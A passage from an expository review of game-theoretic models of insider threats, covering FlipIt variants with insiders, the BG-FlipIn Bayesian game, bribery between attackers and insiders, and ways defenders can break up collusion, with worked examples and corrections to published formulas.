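The defender first announces a rate. The insider then either makes the attacker a take-it-or-leave-it offer or quietly helps the defender, and the attacker decides last. Feng and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and using the result to solve the one before it.

The attacker attacks if the average gap between defensive moves, $1/d$, is longer than $1/w' + C_A$. With a delay of 10 days and an attack cost of 1, that is 11 days. The insider works out what the attacker would do at each level of help and picks the most profitable one. In the main version the defender doesn't know that there is an insider, and so solves a game with only the attacker in it. That game has three classes of equilibrium, depending on the defence cost:

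| Defence cost ($C_A = 1$, $w = 0.1$) | Defender's average rate | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 8.1 | $w/(1 + C_A w)$, or once every 11 days | Stays out |
| About 8.1 to 20 | $\sqrt{2w/C_D} - w$ | Attacks |
| 20 or more | Never moves | Attacks and keeps control |

At the lowest costs, the attacker already stays out, so the insider can't help the defender and either sells information or does nothing. In the middle range, a sufficiently powerful insider can lengthen the delay until the attacker gives up. A weaker one may help the defender a little, sell information or do nothing. Once the defender has given up, the insider does nothing because there are no more defensive moves to report or conceal.

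### Which side the insider takes

Feng and colleagues' main example has an insider with a power of 0.3, a fee of 0.25 and an insider cost of 0.05. They report that the insider hurts the defender when the defence cost is below 8.2, helps from 8.2 to 10.5, and hurts again from 10.5 to 11.9. Their formulas give nearly the same first two switching points, 8.1 and 10.6, but the attacker should go on buying the insider's full help until the cost is about 13. These payoffs follow from the same formulas:

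| Defence cost | Defender's payoff without an insider | Defender's payoff with the insider | The insider helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | Attacker |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.10 | Attacker |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.38 | Defender |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Defender |
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | Attacker |

A defender whose cost falls from 9 to 8 loses almost three quarters of its payoff. At a cost of 8, the defender moves every 11 days, just often enough to keep the attacker out. If the insider sells a tip-off, the attacker comes in and the organisation loses 0.177. The insider bears 30 per cent of that loss, or 0.053, and receives a fee of 0.075 less a personal cost of 0.015. Selling therefore leaves the insider 0.007 better off, whereas a loyal insider earns nothing because nobody is attacking.

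At a cost of 9, the defender moves only every 20 days and tolerates attacks. The insider can now protect part of their own stake by slowing the attacker down. This is worth 0.035 after costs, compared with 0.027 for selling. At a cost of 11, the defender moves even less often, and the attacker holds the system nearly half the time even without help. Selling then does less additional harm to the insider's stake than before, so the insider goes back to selling.

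Feng and colleagues also compare insiders with powers of 0.2 and 0.8, this time with a fee of 0.4. The less powerful insider tends to help the attacker. The more powerful one never hurts the defender, and it raises the defence cost at which the attacker enters from 7.6 to 14.2. The formulas give entry points of about 8.1 and 14.0. The 7.6 must be a misprint or a misreading of a graph, because the main example has the same attack cost and the same delay, and the paper puts the attacker's entry there at 8.2.

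With the powerful insider, the defender's payoff roughly doubles, from 0.27 to 0.56, when the defence cost rises from 8 to 9. The defender moves less often because it expects to lose some control, and the insider then secretly prevents the attacks. A defender with a lower move cost would have borne the full cost of that protection itself.

Feng and colleagues conclude that attackers will approach less powerful employees, and that organisations should watch those employees more closely and separate their duties. This depends on an assumption that seems doubtful. In the model, $\rho$ measures both how much the insider gains when the organisation does well and how much the insider can change the delay. The model therefore cannot represent a system administrator who has access to everything but no shares in the company, and so has a great deal of influence and very little stake. An attacker would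 probably prefer this kind of insider to any other.

### What if the defender knows?

A defender who knows about the insider can choose a rate that makes it worthwhile for the insider to stay loyal. The table gives the defender's payoff for three rates, again with a defence cost of 8 and the fee of 0.25, assuming, as usual, that an indifferent attacker stays out.

| Defender moves on average every | No insider | Insider with power 0.2 | Insider with power 0.3 |
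|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 11 days | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 15.3 days | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

If the insider's power is 0.3, the defender should slow down from acting once every 11 days to once every 15.3 days. This makes an attack worthwhile, and the insider's best choice is then to lengthen the delay just enough to stop it. The defender's payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.48.

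Feng and colleagues find the same pattern using a computer search, with a shorter delay and a power of 0.2. The defender always does better by knowing that an insider is present. A defender who wrongly assumes there is an insider does worse than one who knows there isn't, because the mistaken defender slows down and waits for help that never comes. In the table this mistake makes little difference (0.268 instead of 0.273), but the difference could be larger at other costs.

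The greater danger is misjudging what kind of insider the defender faces. The schedule that wins over an insider with a power of 0.3 doesn't win over one with a power of 0.2, who still sells the tip-off. Feng and colleagues advise an uncertain defender to move slightly more often than would be best against the attacker alone. In the example, moving every 10 days makes the tip-off worth less than its price, so the defender gets 0.20 in all three columns. A later section covers *BG-FlipIn*, which addresses the wider problem of an insider whose motive is unknown.

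### How much survives the correction?

The correct formula for the attacker's share of control is $w'/(w'+d)$. Exponential timing has no memory, so an attacker who has just noticed a defender's move can expect to wait the full average gap, $1/d$, for the next one. The attacker should therefore attack whenever $1/d$ is more than $C_A$, however long it took to notice the move. With an attack cost of 1, the defender has to move once a day to keep the attacker out, not once every 11 days.

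So an insider who lengthens the delay can reduce the time the attacker spends in control but can't keep the attacker out. This removes the powerful insider's strongest effect, which was to hold off the attacker until the defence cost reached 14.

Correcting the share in the main example, with everything else unchanged, also changes which side the insider helps. The attacker never hires the insider, because a quicker warning is always worth less than the fee of 0.25. The insider helps the defender when the defence cost is between about 0.38 and 7.3, and otherwise does nothing. With a lower fee, the attacker might sometimes hire the insider, but would still gain less from doing so than in the original example.

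A lower defence cost can still reduce the defender's payoff, but only slightly. If the cost falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the payoff falls from 0.69 to 0.66, because the defender now moves often enough that the insider no longer thinks helping is worth the effort. As before, whether an insider helps the defender depends on how much damage is left to prevent.

### Committing first against two opponents

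A defender who faces only an attacker is never worse off for committing first, if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. When an insider can also respond, committing first can leave the defender worse off, because the insider's response may change what the attacker does.

In the railway example, suppose the signaller takes a small risk by tipping off the thief and gets paid only if the thief acts on the tip. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the railway patrols 4 nights in 15, the thief ignores tips and tries to steal one night in 14, and the signaller keeps quiet. Nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The signaller, for example, would take a risk by tipping off the thief and wouldn't get paid. The railway's expected loss is 2.

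Now suppose the railway commits to the same 4 nights in 15, the signaller decides whether to tip off the thief, and the thief moves last. The signaller sends a tip, knowing that the thief will act on it. The thief steals on every unpatrolled night, and the railway's expected loss rises to 21.1. The railway could avoid this by patrolling every night, at a cost of 2. But if it has only enough staff for half the nights, its best commitment costs 15, which is far worse than the Nash equilibrium.

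Since the order of moves matters this much, a defender would like to know when the best commitment is also a Nash strategy. Xu and colleagues give the conditions for a class of three-player games. Roughly, the direction in which the defender and the insider each want to change their own choice must stay the same whether they treat the other players' behaviour as fixed or anticipate their reactions. The conditions are also met if the defender would not want to change the committed strategy when the others' behaviour is fixed.

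In their version of the 2015 game, these conditions usually fail. If the insider sells $y$ and nothing limits the defender's rate, the two strategies are

$$\text{commitment: } d = \frac{(1-y)^2C_A}{8C_D^2} \qquad \text{Nash: } d = \frac{(1-y)^2C_A}{2C_D^2}$$

The Nash rate is always four times the commitment rate. This ratio is the same in ordinary FlipIt when the defender tolerates attacks, so the insider doesn't cause it. The insider's information lowers both rates in the same proportion.

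The two strategies coincide only when some limit forces them together. Let $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest rates open to the defender. If even the commitment rate is above the maximum, the defender moves at the maximum in both cases. If even the Nash rate is below the minimum, the defender moves at the minimum in both. These conditions are

$$\frac{C_A}{C_D^2} \ge \frac{8d_{\max}}{(1-y)^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{C_A}{C_D^2} \le \frac{2d_{\min}}{(1-y)^2}$$

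where $y$ is the most the insider can sell. (Xu and colleagues put the insider's smallest possible sale in the second condition. This looks like a slip, since the insider sells the maximum in both equilibria, and it makes the condition stricter than it needs to be.)

In the earlier example, with an attack cost of 0.5, a defence cost of 1 and a sale of 0.2, the defender would reset every 25 days under commitment and about every 6 days in Nash equilibrium. If the staff can manage only one reset every 30 days, both strategies become one reset every 30 days. If company policy requires a reset at least every 5 days, both become one reset every 5 days. In either case the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker and the insider are watching.

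Whether the limit makes the two strategies coincide depends on $C_A/C_D^2$, not on the cost ratio $C_A/C_D$. If both costs double, the cost ratio stays the same but $C_A/C_D^2$ halves. The defender in the example would then move every 50 days under commitment and every 12.5 days in Nash equilibrium, so a limit of one reset every 30 days would no longer make the strategies coincide. The cost ratio still gives a rough indication, because a defender with a low move cost is more likely to move as often as the limit allows. In simulations, Xu and colleagues find that the two equilibria coincide more often as the cost ratio rises.

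Those simulations use attack costs from 0.44 to 1.25 and defence costs from 0.15 to 0.55, so the defence cost is nearly always lower. In ordinary FlipIt, a defender with lower costs would normally move more often than the attacker, but the payoffs in this version are correct only when the attacker moves more often. The result is therefore more reliable for a defender whose move cost is high, or whose staff can't move often enough to use a cost advantage.

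## What should a defender do when the insider's motive is unknown?

When an employee leaks customer files, the company may not know whether the employee sold them to an attacker, stole them for personal use or emailed them by mistake. *BG-FlipIn*, by Jiao, Chen and Hong, distinguishes these motives by what each insider stands to gain. Let $x$ be the share of time that the defender controls the resource, $\gamma$ the fraction of the defender's resource that the insider takes or leaks, $C_I$ the insider's cost per unit, and $B$ the attacker's fee per unit.

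| Insider | Gains | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | What they steal | $\gamma(x - C_I)$ |
| Corrupt | A fee from the attacker | $\gamma(B - C_I)$ |
| Inadvertent | Nothing | 0 |

A malicious insider steals only if the defender controls enough of the resource to make theft worthwhile ($x > C_I$). A corrupt insider helps whenever the fee exceeds the cost. An inadvertent insider doesn't know about the game and has nothing to maximise. The defender loses $x\gamma$ in every case, so the motive matters only because it affects how much the insider takes and how the attacker behaves.

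### Sellers and careless employees

The earlier model of Chen and colleagues compares an inadvertent insider with one who sells information to the attacker. They call the seller malicious, but *BG-FlipIn* would call the same person corrupt. With the attack rate $\alpha$ and the recapture rate $\beta$ defined as before, the defender's long-run cost is

$$\left[p_D(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma^2 + q_D\beta^2\right]\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^2$$

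where $p_D$, which is below 1, is the weight on lost resources and $q_D$ is the cost of effort. The attacker's cost has the same form.

The seller deals in everything or nothing because of how the profit formula treats small sales. Let $S$ be the square of the share that is still secure. The part of the profit that depends on $\gamma$ is

$$\gamma^2\left(S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - q_I\gamma$$

where $q_I$ measures the risk of detection. The first small sale brings in almost nothing but carries a risk. If $S$ is above one half, each further unit is worth more than the last, so if any sale pays, the largest pays best. Selling everything is profitable when $S$ is more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + q_I$. Even with no risk of detection, the organisation has to hold at least 71 per cent of its resources before the insider will sell any information.

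Chen and colleagues conclude that a defender should defend at least as actively against an inadvertent insider as against a corrupt one, although the corrupt insider costs more. All the values in the next table except 4.4 are theirs.

| Attacker's effort cost | Insider | Attack rate | Defence rate | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 | Inadvertent | 0.133 | 1 | 0.076 |
| 7.14 | Corrupt | 0.140 | 1 | 0.083 |
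| 4.4 | Inadvertent | 0.216 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4.4 | Corrupt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

When attacks are expensive, the insider's motive hardly matters. The corrupt insider makes the attacker slightly faster, but the reason is rather artificial. The fee is proportional to the secure share $S$, so the attacker reduces $S$ quickly to lower the fee.

When attacks have a lower effort cost, the fee's small effect decides the contest. As in the model of Hu and colleagues, the side with more at stake relative to its effort cost goes to full speed and the other side slows down. The fee raises the attacker's ratio from 0.216 to 0.227, just past the defender's 0.222. The attacker then takes most of the system, and so little remains secure that the insider has nothing worth selling. The defender slows down because it is losing, so its slowdown is a poor reason to recommend less defence when the insider is corrupt.

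The comparison also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. With an inadvertent insider who leaks nothing, an attack rate of 1 and a defence rate of 0.2 are also an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues compare the better equilibrium with an inadvertent insider to the only equilibrium with a corrupt one.

"Nonzero-Sum Security Games with Unequal Costs and Colluding Insiders" recommends heavy monitoring and defence when the defender knows nothing about the insider. In one example, a corrupt insider stops selling once the monitoring level $q_I$ passes 0.14, but an inadvertent one keeps leaking until it passes 0.19, so monitoring strict enough to stop careless leaks also prevents sales. But another result in the paper counts against this advice. When $q_I$ passes 0.19 and the inadvertent leaks stop, the defence rate falls from 1 to 0.16, the attack rate rises from 0.2 to 1, and the defender's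 cost, by the paper's formula, rises from 0.17 to 0.69. This happens because leaks raise the defender's stake from 0.8 to 1, and without them the defender has too little at stake to keep up with the attacker. Real companies presumably don't need leaks to motivate them to defend themselves, so the fault is probably in the formula.

### Does a careless employee calculate?

Chen and colleagues give the inadvertent insider the same profit formula as the seller. They justify this with a proposed "risk budget", in which the organisation rewards prudence and penalises risky behaviour, while the employee gets some entertainment or relief from taking risks. That might describe someone who knowingly breaks the rules to save time. But the formula seems a poor fit for someone who loses a laptop, because it makes the pleasure of carelessness grow with the share of the organisation that is secure, and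 implies that a careless employee leaks either everything or nothing.

Joshi, Rios Insua and Rios, in *Insider Threat Modeling*, treat careless behaviour as a chance event instead. The defender estimates from past records how often it happens under each preventive measure. Only the hostile insider makes a strategic choice. The defender doesn't have to know that insider's payoffs, but draws many possible payoffs at random, works out what the insider would do with each, and uses how often each attack comes up as its probability. The defender then picks the measure with the best average outcome. Joshi and colleagues also include employees who report suspicious behaviour, and warn that intrusive measures may discourage reporting or even turn an employee hostile. A defender who follows the advice to monitor everyone closely should take these risks into account.

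Careless incidents are common enough to estimate in this way. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, negligent or mistaken insiders caused 13.8 incidents a year at the average organisation and cost it $10.3m, while malicious insiders cost it $4.7m. These totals depend on the number of incidents of each kind, so a hostile insider may still do more damage than a careless one. The averages are also high for a typical organisation, because the study included only those that had suffered a material incident. The study's sponsor, DTEX, sells insider-risk software.

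### Four possible equilibria

*BG-FlipIn* takes the timetable version of FlipIt and adds an insider who can take at most a fraction $\gamma_m$. The defender and attacker have payoffs

$$\text{defender: } x(1-\gamma) - C_D d \qquad \text{attacker: } 1 - x - C_A a - B\gamma$$

where $d$ and $a$ are their moves per day, and the attacker pays the last term only if the insider is corrupt. Losing a fraction $\gamma$ makes control worth less to the defender, which has the same effect as raising the defender's move cost to $C_D/(1-\gamma)$. The equilibria take four forms.

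| Faster side | Insider takes | Defender's rate | Attacker's rate | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Nothing | $C_A/(2C_D^2)$ | $1/(2C_D)$ | 0 |
| Attacker | $\gamma_m$ | $C_A(1-\gamma_m)^2/(2C_D^2)$ | $(1-\gamma_m)/(2C_D)$ | 0 |
| Defender | Nothing | $1/(2C_A)$ | $C_D/(2C_A^2)$ | $1 - C_D/C_A$ |
| Defender | $\gamma_m$ | $1/(2C_A)$ | $C_D/[2(1-\gamma_m)C_A^2]$ | $1 - \gamma_m - C_D/C_A$ |

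In the bottom two rows, the defender moves at the same rate whether or not the insider steals. So in this model, if the defender's costs are low enough for it to be the faster side, it has no reason to find out the insider's motive before choosing a rate. The motive still affects the defender's payoff, because it determines how much the insider takes.

### When cheaper defence invites theft

Suppose the defender knows that the insider is malicious, has a unit cost of 0.75, and can take at most 20 per cent, and let $C_A$ be 1. If a defensive move costs $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, the defender controls the resource 74 per cent of the time. Theft isn't quite worthwhile for the insider, and the defender's payoff is 0.47. If the move cost falls to $1/2.6$, or about 0.38, the attacker slows down and the defender's control rises to 76 per cent, but the insider now steals all they can. The defender's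 payoff falls to 0.42 because the defender saves 0.14 on the cost of the contest with the attacker but loses 0.20 to the insider.

*BG-FlipIn* proves that this can happen for any $\gamma_m$ if the insider's unit cost is between 0.5 and 1, but it lists no equilibrium for this insider when the defender's cost is between 0.4 and 0.5. In that range, the insider would want to steal if nobody expected theft, but wouldn't if everyone expected them to take the full 20 per cent. The proof considers only insiders who take nothing or everything, and dismisses the case of an indifferent insider as too rare to matter. In fact that case fills the whole gap. The insider takes just enough to keep $x$ equal to $C_I$, which happens when

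$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{C_A}{2C_D}\cdot\frac{4C_D^2}{C_A^2}\cdot\frac{1}{4(1-C_I)} = 1 - \frac{C_D}{2C_A(1-C_I)}$$

With these numbers, $\gamma = 1 - 2C_D$ and the defender's payoff equals $C_D$. Throughout the gap, reducing the cost of defence therefore lowers the defender's payoff by the same amount.

| Defender's move cost | Insider takes | Defender's payoff | Payoff if the insider's unit cost is uncertain |
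|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.53 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.38 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

*BG-FlipIn* advises a defender in this position either to cut costs as far as possible or to stop cutting just before theft begins, whichever gives the higher payoff. Here, a defender whose move cost is 0.5 should reject any reduction that leaves that cost at 0.3 or higher.

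That advice requires knowing the insider's cost very precisely. The last column assumes that only the insider knows their unit cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. The paradox then disappears, because each reduction in the defender's cost tempts a few more potential thieves, but never enough to cancel the benefit. With these numbers, lowering the defender's cost can do harm only if the range of possible insider costs is narrower than about 0.07.

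The paradox also depends on the insider being able to steal only while the defender is in control. That assumption fits a machine that one person uses at a time, but not a customer list, which an employee can copy whether or not an attacker is also reading it. In that case, the defender's success against the attacker doesn't make theft more attractive.

A defender worried about theft would usually do better to raise the insider's cost than to keep defence expensive. With a move cost of 0.2, raising the insider's unit cost from 0.75 to just above 0.9 prevents the theft and increases the defender's payoff from 0.60 to 0.80, minus the cost of the extra monitoring.

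### Beliefs about the motive

When the motive is unknown, *BG-FlipIn* assigns probability $\theta_M$ to a malicious insider, $\theta_C$ to a corrupt one, and the rest to an inadvertent one. All the players know these probabilities. In a Bayesian game, players have beliefs about one another's types, and in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response given those beliefs.

Normally each type of insider would choose separately, since a thief knows that they are a thief. In *BG-FlipIn*, however, a single $\gamma$ covers all the types and maximises their average payoff:

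$$\theta_M\gamma(x - C_I) + \theta_C\gamma(B - C_I)$$

This averaged insider takes everything possible when

$$x > C_I - \frac{\theta_C}{\theta_M}(B - C_I)$$

and nothing when $x$ is below that level. A higher fee should therefore make the insider more willing to take part. But for a defender who moves faster than the attacker, the theorem in the preprint has the sign of the last term reversed, so a higher fee makes the insider less willing.

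The mistake affects the simulations, including one in which a cloud service passes on sensor readings that an attacker or insider can falsify. The defender's move cost is 0.2, the attacker's is 1, and the insider can affect up to 75 per cent of the resource. Malicious, corrupt and inadvertent insiders are equally likely. Jiao and colleagues compare a "Bayesian" strategy with strategies designed for one known motive, in four experiments of 36 runs each. The Bayesian strategy gives the defender a total payoff of 8.3 to 8.7 in each experiment. The single-motive strategies give 5.8 when they match the insider's motive every time and 5.3 when they match it a quarter of the time.

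In all of these runs the defender moves once every two days. The attacker's rate changes because each "strategy" sets the behaviour of both sides. The attacker moves 0.1 times a day in the Bayesian strategy and 0.4 times a day in the strategies for malicious and corrupt insiders. The lower rate would be right if the insider took nothing, as the reversed sign implies. With the correct sign, the averaged insider takes the full 75 per cent and the Bayesian attacker also moves 0.4 times a day. The defender's total would then be about 4.5, which is worse than with the single-motive strategies. The correction also eliminates the range of costs in which, according to *BG-FlipIn*, the Bayesian strategy beats all three alternatives.

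### Does the chance of carelessness matter?

A theorem in *BG-FlipIn* states that the probability of an inadvertent insider affects neither the equilibrium nor the defender's payoff. The inadvertent insider's payoff is always zero, so it drops out of the average, leaving only the ratio of corrupt to malicious insiders. The equilibrium is the same whether the insider is 10 per cent or 80 per cent likely to be inadvertent, provided that the other two motives stay as likely as each other.

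This follows only because the careless insider leaks exactly as much as the averaged insider chooses to take. Suppose instead that a careless insider leaks 5 per cent by accident, while malicious and corrupt insiders each take 20 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of carelessness, the expected leak is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$$

and with a 10 per cent chance it is 0.185. If the defender's move cost is 0.3 and the attacker's is 1, the defender's payoff falls from 0.62 to about 0.52. The defender's rate stays at one move every two days, so in this case the theorem is right about what the defender should do but wrong about how well it turns out. If the attacker is the faster side, the defender's rate changes as well, because it depends on the expected leak.

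### Would the attacker pay?

In *BG-FlipIn* the corrupt insider decides how much to leak and the attacker has to pay for it. To see whether the attacker would agree, compare the attacker's equilibrium payoff with and without the insider. When $C_A$ is no more than $C_D$, the payoff is $1 - C_A/C_D$ without the insider and

$$1 - (1-\gamma)\frac{C_A}{C_D} - B\gamma$$

with one. The difference is $\gamma(C_A/C_D - B)$, so the deal benefits the attacker only if the fee per unit is below the cost ratio. Since the attacker doesn't receive the leaked resource, the benefit comes entirely from the defender, who has less left to protect and so moves less often.

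The table shows what happens at other cost ratios when the insider leaks 20 per cent.

| Cost ratio $C_A/C_D$ | Attacker's payoff without the insider | With the insider, before the fee | Highest fee per unit worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1.25 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insider is worth most to the attacker when the two sides' costs are equal. Once the defender's advantage is large enough to outweigh the leak, the attacker gets nothing from the contest and still owes the fee. In the cloud-service simulation, the fee is 1.01 per unit and the insider leaks 75 per cent, so the attacker's payoff with a corrupt insider is about −0.76, compared with zero for refusing the deal. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *BG-FlipIn* reports three applications instead of two, but mentions no change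 to the attacker's payoff and no test of whether the attacker would pay.

A natural repair is to add what the corrupt insider leaks, $x\gamma$, to the attacker's payoff. The highest acceptable fee is still the cost ratio when attacks cost no more than defence, but it becomes 1 when defence costs less, however large the defender's advantage. A bribe makes sense even against a strong defender because the attacker can now profit from the leak without winning the contest for control.

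With this repair, the defender's best rate depends on the motive. An attacker who already receives part of the resource from an insider has less to gain from taking control, so the defender can move less often and still keep that attacker out. If $C_A$ is 1 and the insider takes 20 per cent, the defender needs 0.4 moves a day when the insider is corrupt and 0.5 when the insider is malicious. The next table gives the defender's payoff from committing to each rate. It assumes a move cost of 0.3, a malicious insider whose unit cost is 0.75, and an attacker who stays out when indifferent.

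| Defender's moves per day | Insider is corrupt | Insider is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The defender loses 0.03 by moving too often and 0.32 by moving too rarely, which lets the attacker in. The defender should choose the slower rate only if the chance that the insider is corrupt exceeds about 91 per cent.

### Learning the motive

*BG-FlipIn* keeps the defender's beliefs fixed, and its authors count it as an advantage that the defender never has to investigate the insider. But the game goes on forever, which gives the defender plenty of time to learn. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an employee is a thief. If a thief makes an unusually large download in one week out of five and an honest employee in one week out of a hundred, a single large download raises the probability to

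$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.69$$

A thief who knows this will try to behave like everyone else. *A Bayesian Game Approach to Insider Threats to Nuclear Security* models this problem for a nuclear facility, with a defender who updates beliefs after seeing what the insider does. In some of its equilibria, different types of insider act differently, so the defender can tell them apart. In others, all types act alike and the defender learns nothing. Some equilibria fall between these two cases.

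Decoys can make it harder for a thief to blend in, because an honest employee has little reason to copy a fake customer database. Chen and colleagues suggest using decoys to raise a seller's risk of detection. Decoys would also raise a malicious insider's risk, so the defender doesn't need to know which of the two is present. Huang and Zhu (2020), who study deception as a defence against insiders, cite an industry success story in which deception cut the cost of data breaches by 51.4 per cent. That figure is for data breaches in general, so it is only weak evidence about insiders.

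## When do an attacker and an insider strike a deal, and what prevents it?

A corrupt deal needs a price that suits both sides. Suppose an insider's help is worth $G$ to the attacker and costs the insider $e$ in effort. The defender detects the deal with probability $q$, and the insider then suffers a penalty $F$. If the attacker pays a bribe $b$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{attacker: } G - b \qquad \text{insider: } b - e - qF \qquad \text{together: } G - e - qF$$

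The insider will accept no less than $e + qF$ and the attacker will pay at most $G$, so both can gain only if $G > e + qF$. The table uses a gain of $G = 100$, an effort cost of $e = 10$ and a penalty of $F = 300$.

| Chance of detection | Insider's lowest price | Attacker's highest price | Gain to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | 130 | 100 | None |

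At 20 per cent, any bribe from 70 to 100 suits both sides. At 30 per cent, that range disappears. Bargaining skill affects where in the range the bribe falls, but not whether the range exists.

The bribe cancels out of the total, like the thief's payment to the signaller, so it doesn't matter much which of them bears the penalty. If the attacker also faced a penalty of 150 at a 20 per cent chance of detection, the attacker's highest price would fall from 100 to 70, which closes the range just as well. But a penalty deters a person only up to the amount they have to lose. An insider who has only 200 treats a fine of 300 as a fine of 200, and will help for 50 instead of 70.

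### Acting together or separately

Only the total matters if the attacker and the insider act as one coalition. Most earlier models, however, treat them as separate players. For example, *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* and Hu and colleagues both use three-player games. Joshi and colleagues note that these games have a Nash equilibrium. Even in equilibrium, two players might gain by changing their strategies together.

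In the railway equilibrium with patrols on 4 nights in 15, for example, the signaller keeps quiet and the thief ignores tips. If they agree to change strategies together, the thief can steal on the 11 nights in 15 without patrols, for an expected payoff of about 2.9 a night that the two can share.

When a model fixes the price, treating the players separately can also hide a deal that would benefit both. In the game that Xu and colleagues analyse, the attacker would rather not buy the insider's information. In the example with an attack cost of 0.5 and a defender who moves every 16 days, the information is worth 0.05 to the attacker, and selling it reduces the value of the insider's stake by 0.005. Any payment between 0.005 and 0.05 would benefit both, but the game sets the payment at 0.2.

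Coalition analysis has the opposite fault, since it assumes that criminals keep their promises to each other. In Spengler's (2012) *Endogenous Detection of Collaborative Crime*, the briber pays first and the official then decides whether to reciprocate. Reciprocating brings the official an extra benefit $r$ but adds a penalty $p$ to the one for taking the bribe, so the official reciprocates only if $r > qp$. In the example above, an insider who has already received 80 and faces a penalty only for helping would save 70 by doing nothing, so an attacker who foresees this won't pay.

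An insider may take the bribe and then not help, but criminals can get round this problem by paying in instalments or dealing repeatedly. The defender can make the problem worse by moving part of the penalty from taking the bribe to delivering the help. This gives the insider more reason to cheat the attacker, though the pair's combined payoff from a completed deal stays the same. The coalition condition includes some deals that would collapse for lack of trust, so it is the cautious one for a defender to use.

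### Breaking up an equal partnership

A defender may be able to exploit the way partners share their gains. Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*, study a defender and two attackers, each with their own targets. The attackers can work alone and keep what they take, or collude and split everything equally. Collusion adds a bonus $\varepsilon$ to each successful attack, and the defender loses the same amount. Poachers, for example, can save money by sharing storage and transport.

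Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be what the attackers expect to earn alone, with $k_1$ the larger. Together they can expect at most $k_1 + k_2 + 2\varepsilon$. The better-off attacker is sure to refuse an equal split if

$$k_1 > \frac{k_1 + k_2 + 2\varepsilon}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k_1 - k_2 > 2\varepsilon$$

The defender can therefore break up the partnership by protecting one attacker's targets more heavily than the other's. The resulting gap between the attackers' earnings never needs to be more than twice the bonus. The next table uses a bonus of 1 and assumes that both attacks succeed.

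| Attacker 1 alone | Attacker 2 alone | Each one's half if they collude | Does attacker 1 agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 5.9 | 4.1 | 6 | Yes |
| 6.1 | 3.9 | 6 | No |

The necessary gap is usually smaller because failed attacks earn no bonus. If $m$ patrols cover $n$ targets of similar value, Gholami and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly $2\varepsilon(1 - m/n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the bonus. With 6 patrols and 18 targets, the gap is about 1.33 times the bonus.

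The researchers tested the idea on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant played a poacher hunting hippos in one half of an African national park, and another player had the other half. Each half had nine cells, and participants could see the number of hippos and the chance of capture in every cell. They decided where to put a snare and whether to collude. The bonus was 1, and a captured poacher lost 1. After a practice game and a game that tested their understanding of the rules, participants played one game that counted. The researchers used two layouts of hippos and set the gap between the two sides at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

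The theory predicted that rational players would stop colluding at a gap of 0.9 in one layout and 0.8 in the other, and that the defender's loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.5. In the experiment, fewer of the advantaged players colluded as the gap grew, but some still did when they would have earned more alone. Disadvantaged players were keen to collude at every gap. The defender's average loss changed gradually and was lowest at a larger gap than predicted.

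One explanation is that people dislike unequal outcomes even when they benefit from them. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues) notes that an equal split is the most common choice in standard bargaining experiments. It also reports that defences based on participants' actual behaviour did better against people than defences designed for rational attackers.

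But the method relies on the attackers splitting their gains equally. In the last row of the table, the two attackers earn 10 separately and 12 together. If they could divide the 12 freely, attacker 1 could take 7.1 and attacker 2 could take 4.9, leaving each 1 better off. There is always a bonus to share, however unequal the protection. With unrestricted side payments, the defender in effect faces a single attacker and can reduce the bonus only by adding cover to the targets that attacker chooses. The experiment doesn't test this because the participants couldn't negotiate their shares. Unequal protection might work against poachers who always split equally, but it seems much less useful against an attacker and an insider, who can agree on any fee.

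### Cutting the links between attackers

A defender can also stop conspirators from reaching one another. *Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) models terrorist groups that have different skills and can combine those skills only if a chain of contacts connects the groups. Attacking each type of target requires certain skills, and each group can use a skill in only a limited number of attacks. The defender spends resources to cut links between groups, for example by blocking bank accounts or shutting down front companies.

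Suppose three groups, A, B and C, are connected in a line. Any two linked groups can mount an attack worth 50, and all three together can mount one worth 100. Cutting the link between A and B costs 20, and cutting the link between B and C costs 60.

| Links cut | Value of attacks | Cost of cutting | Defender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
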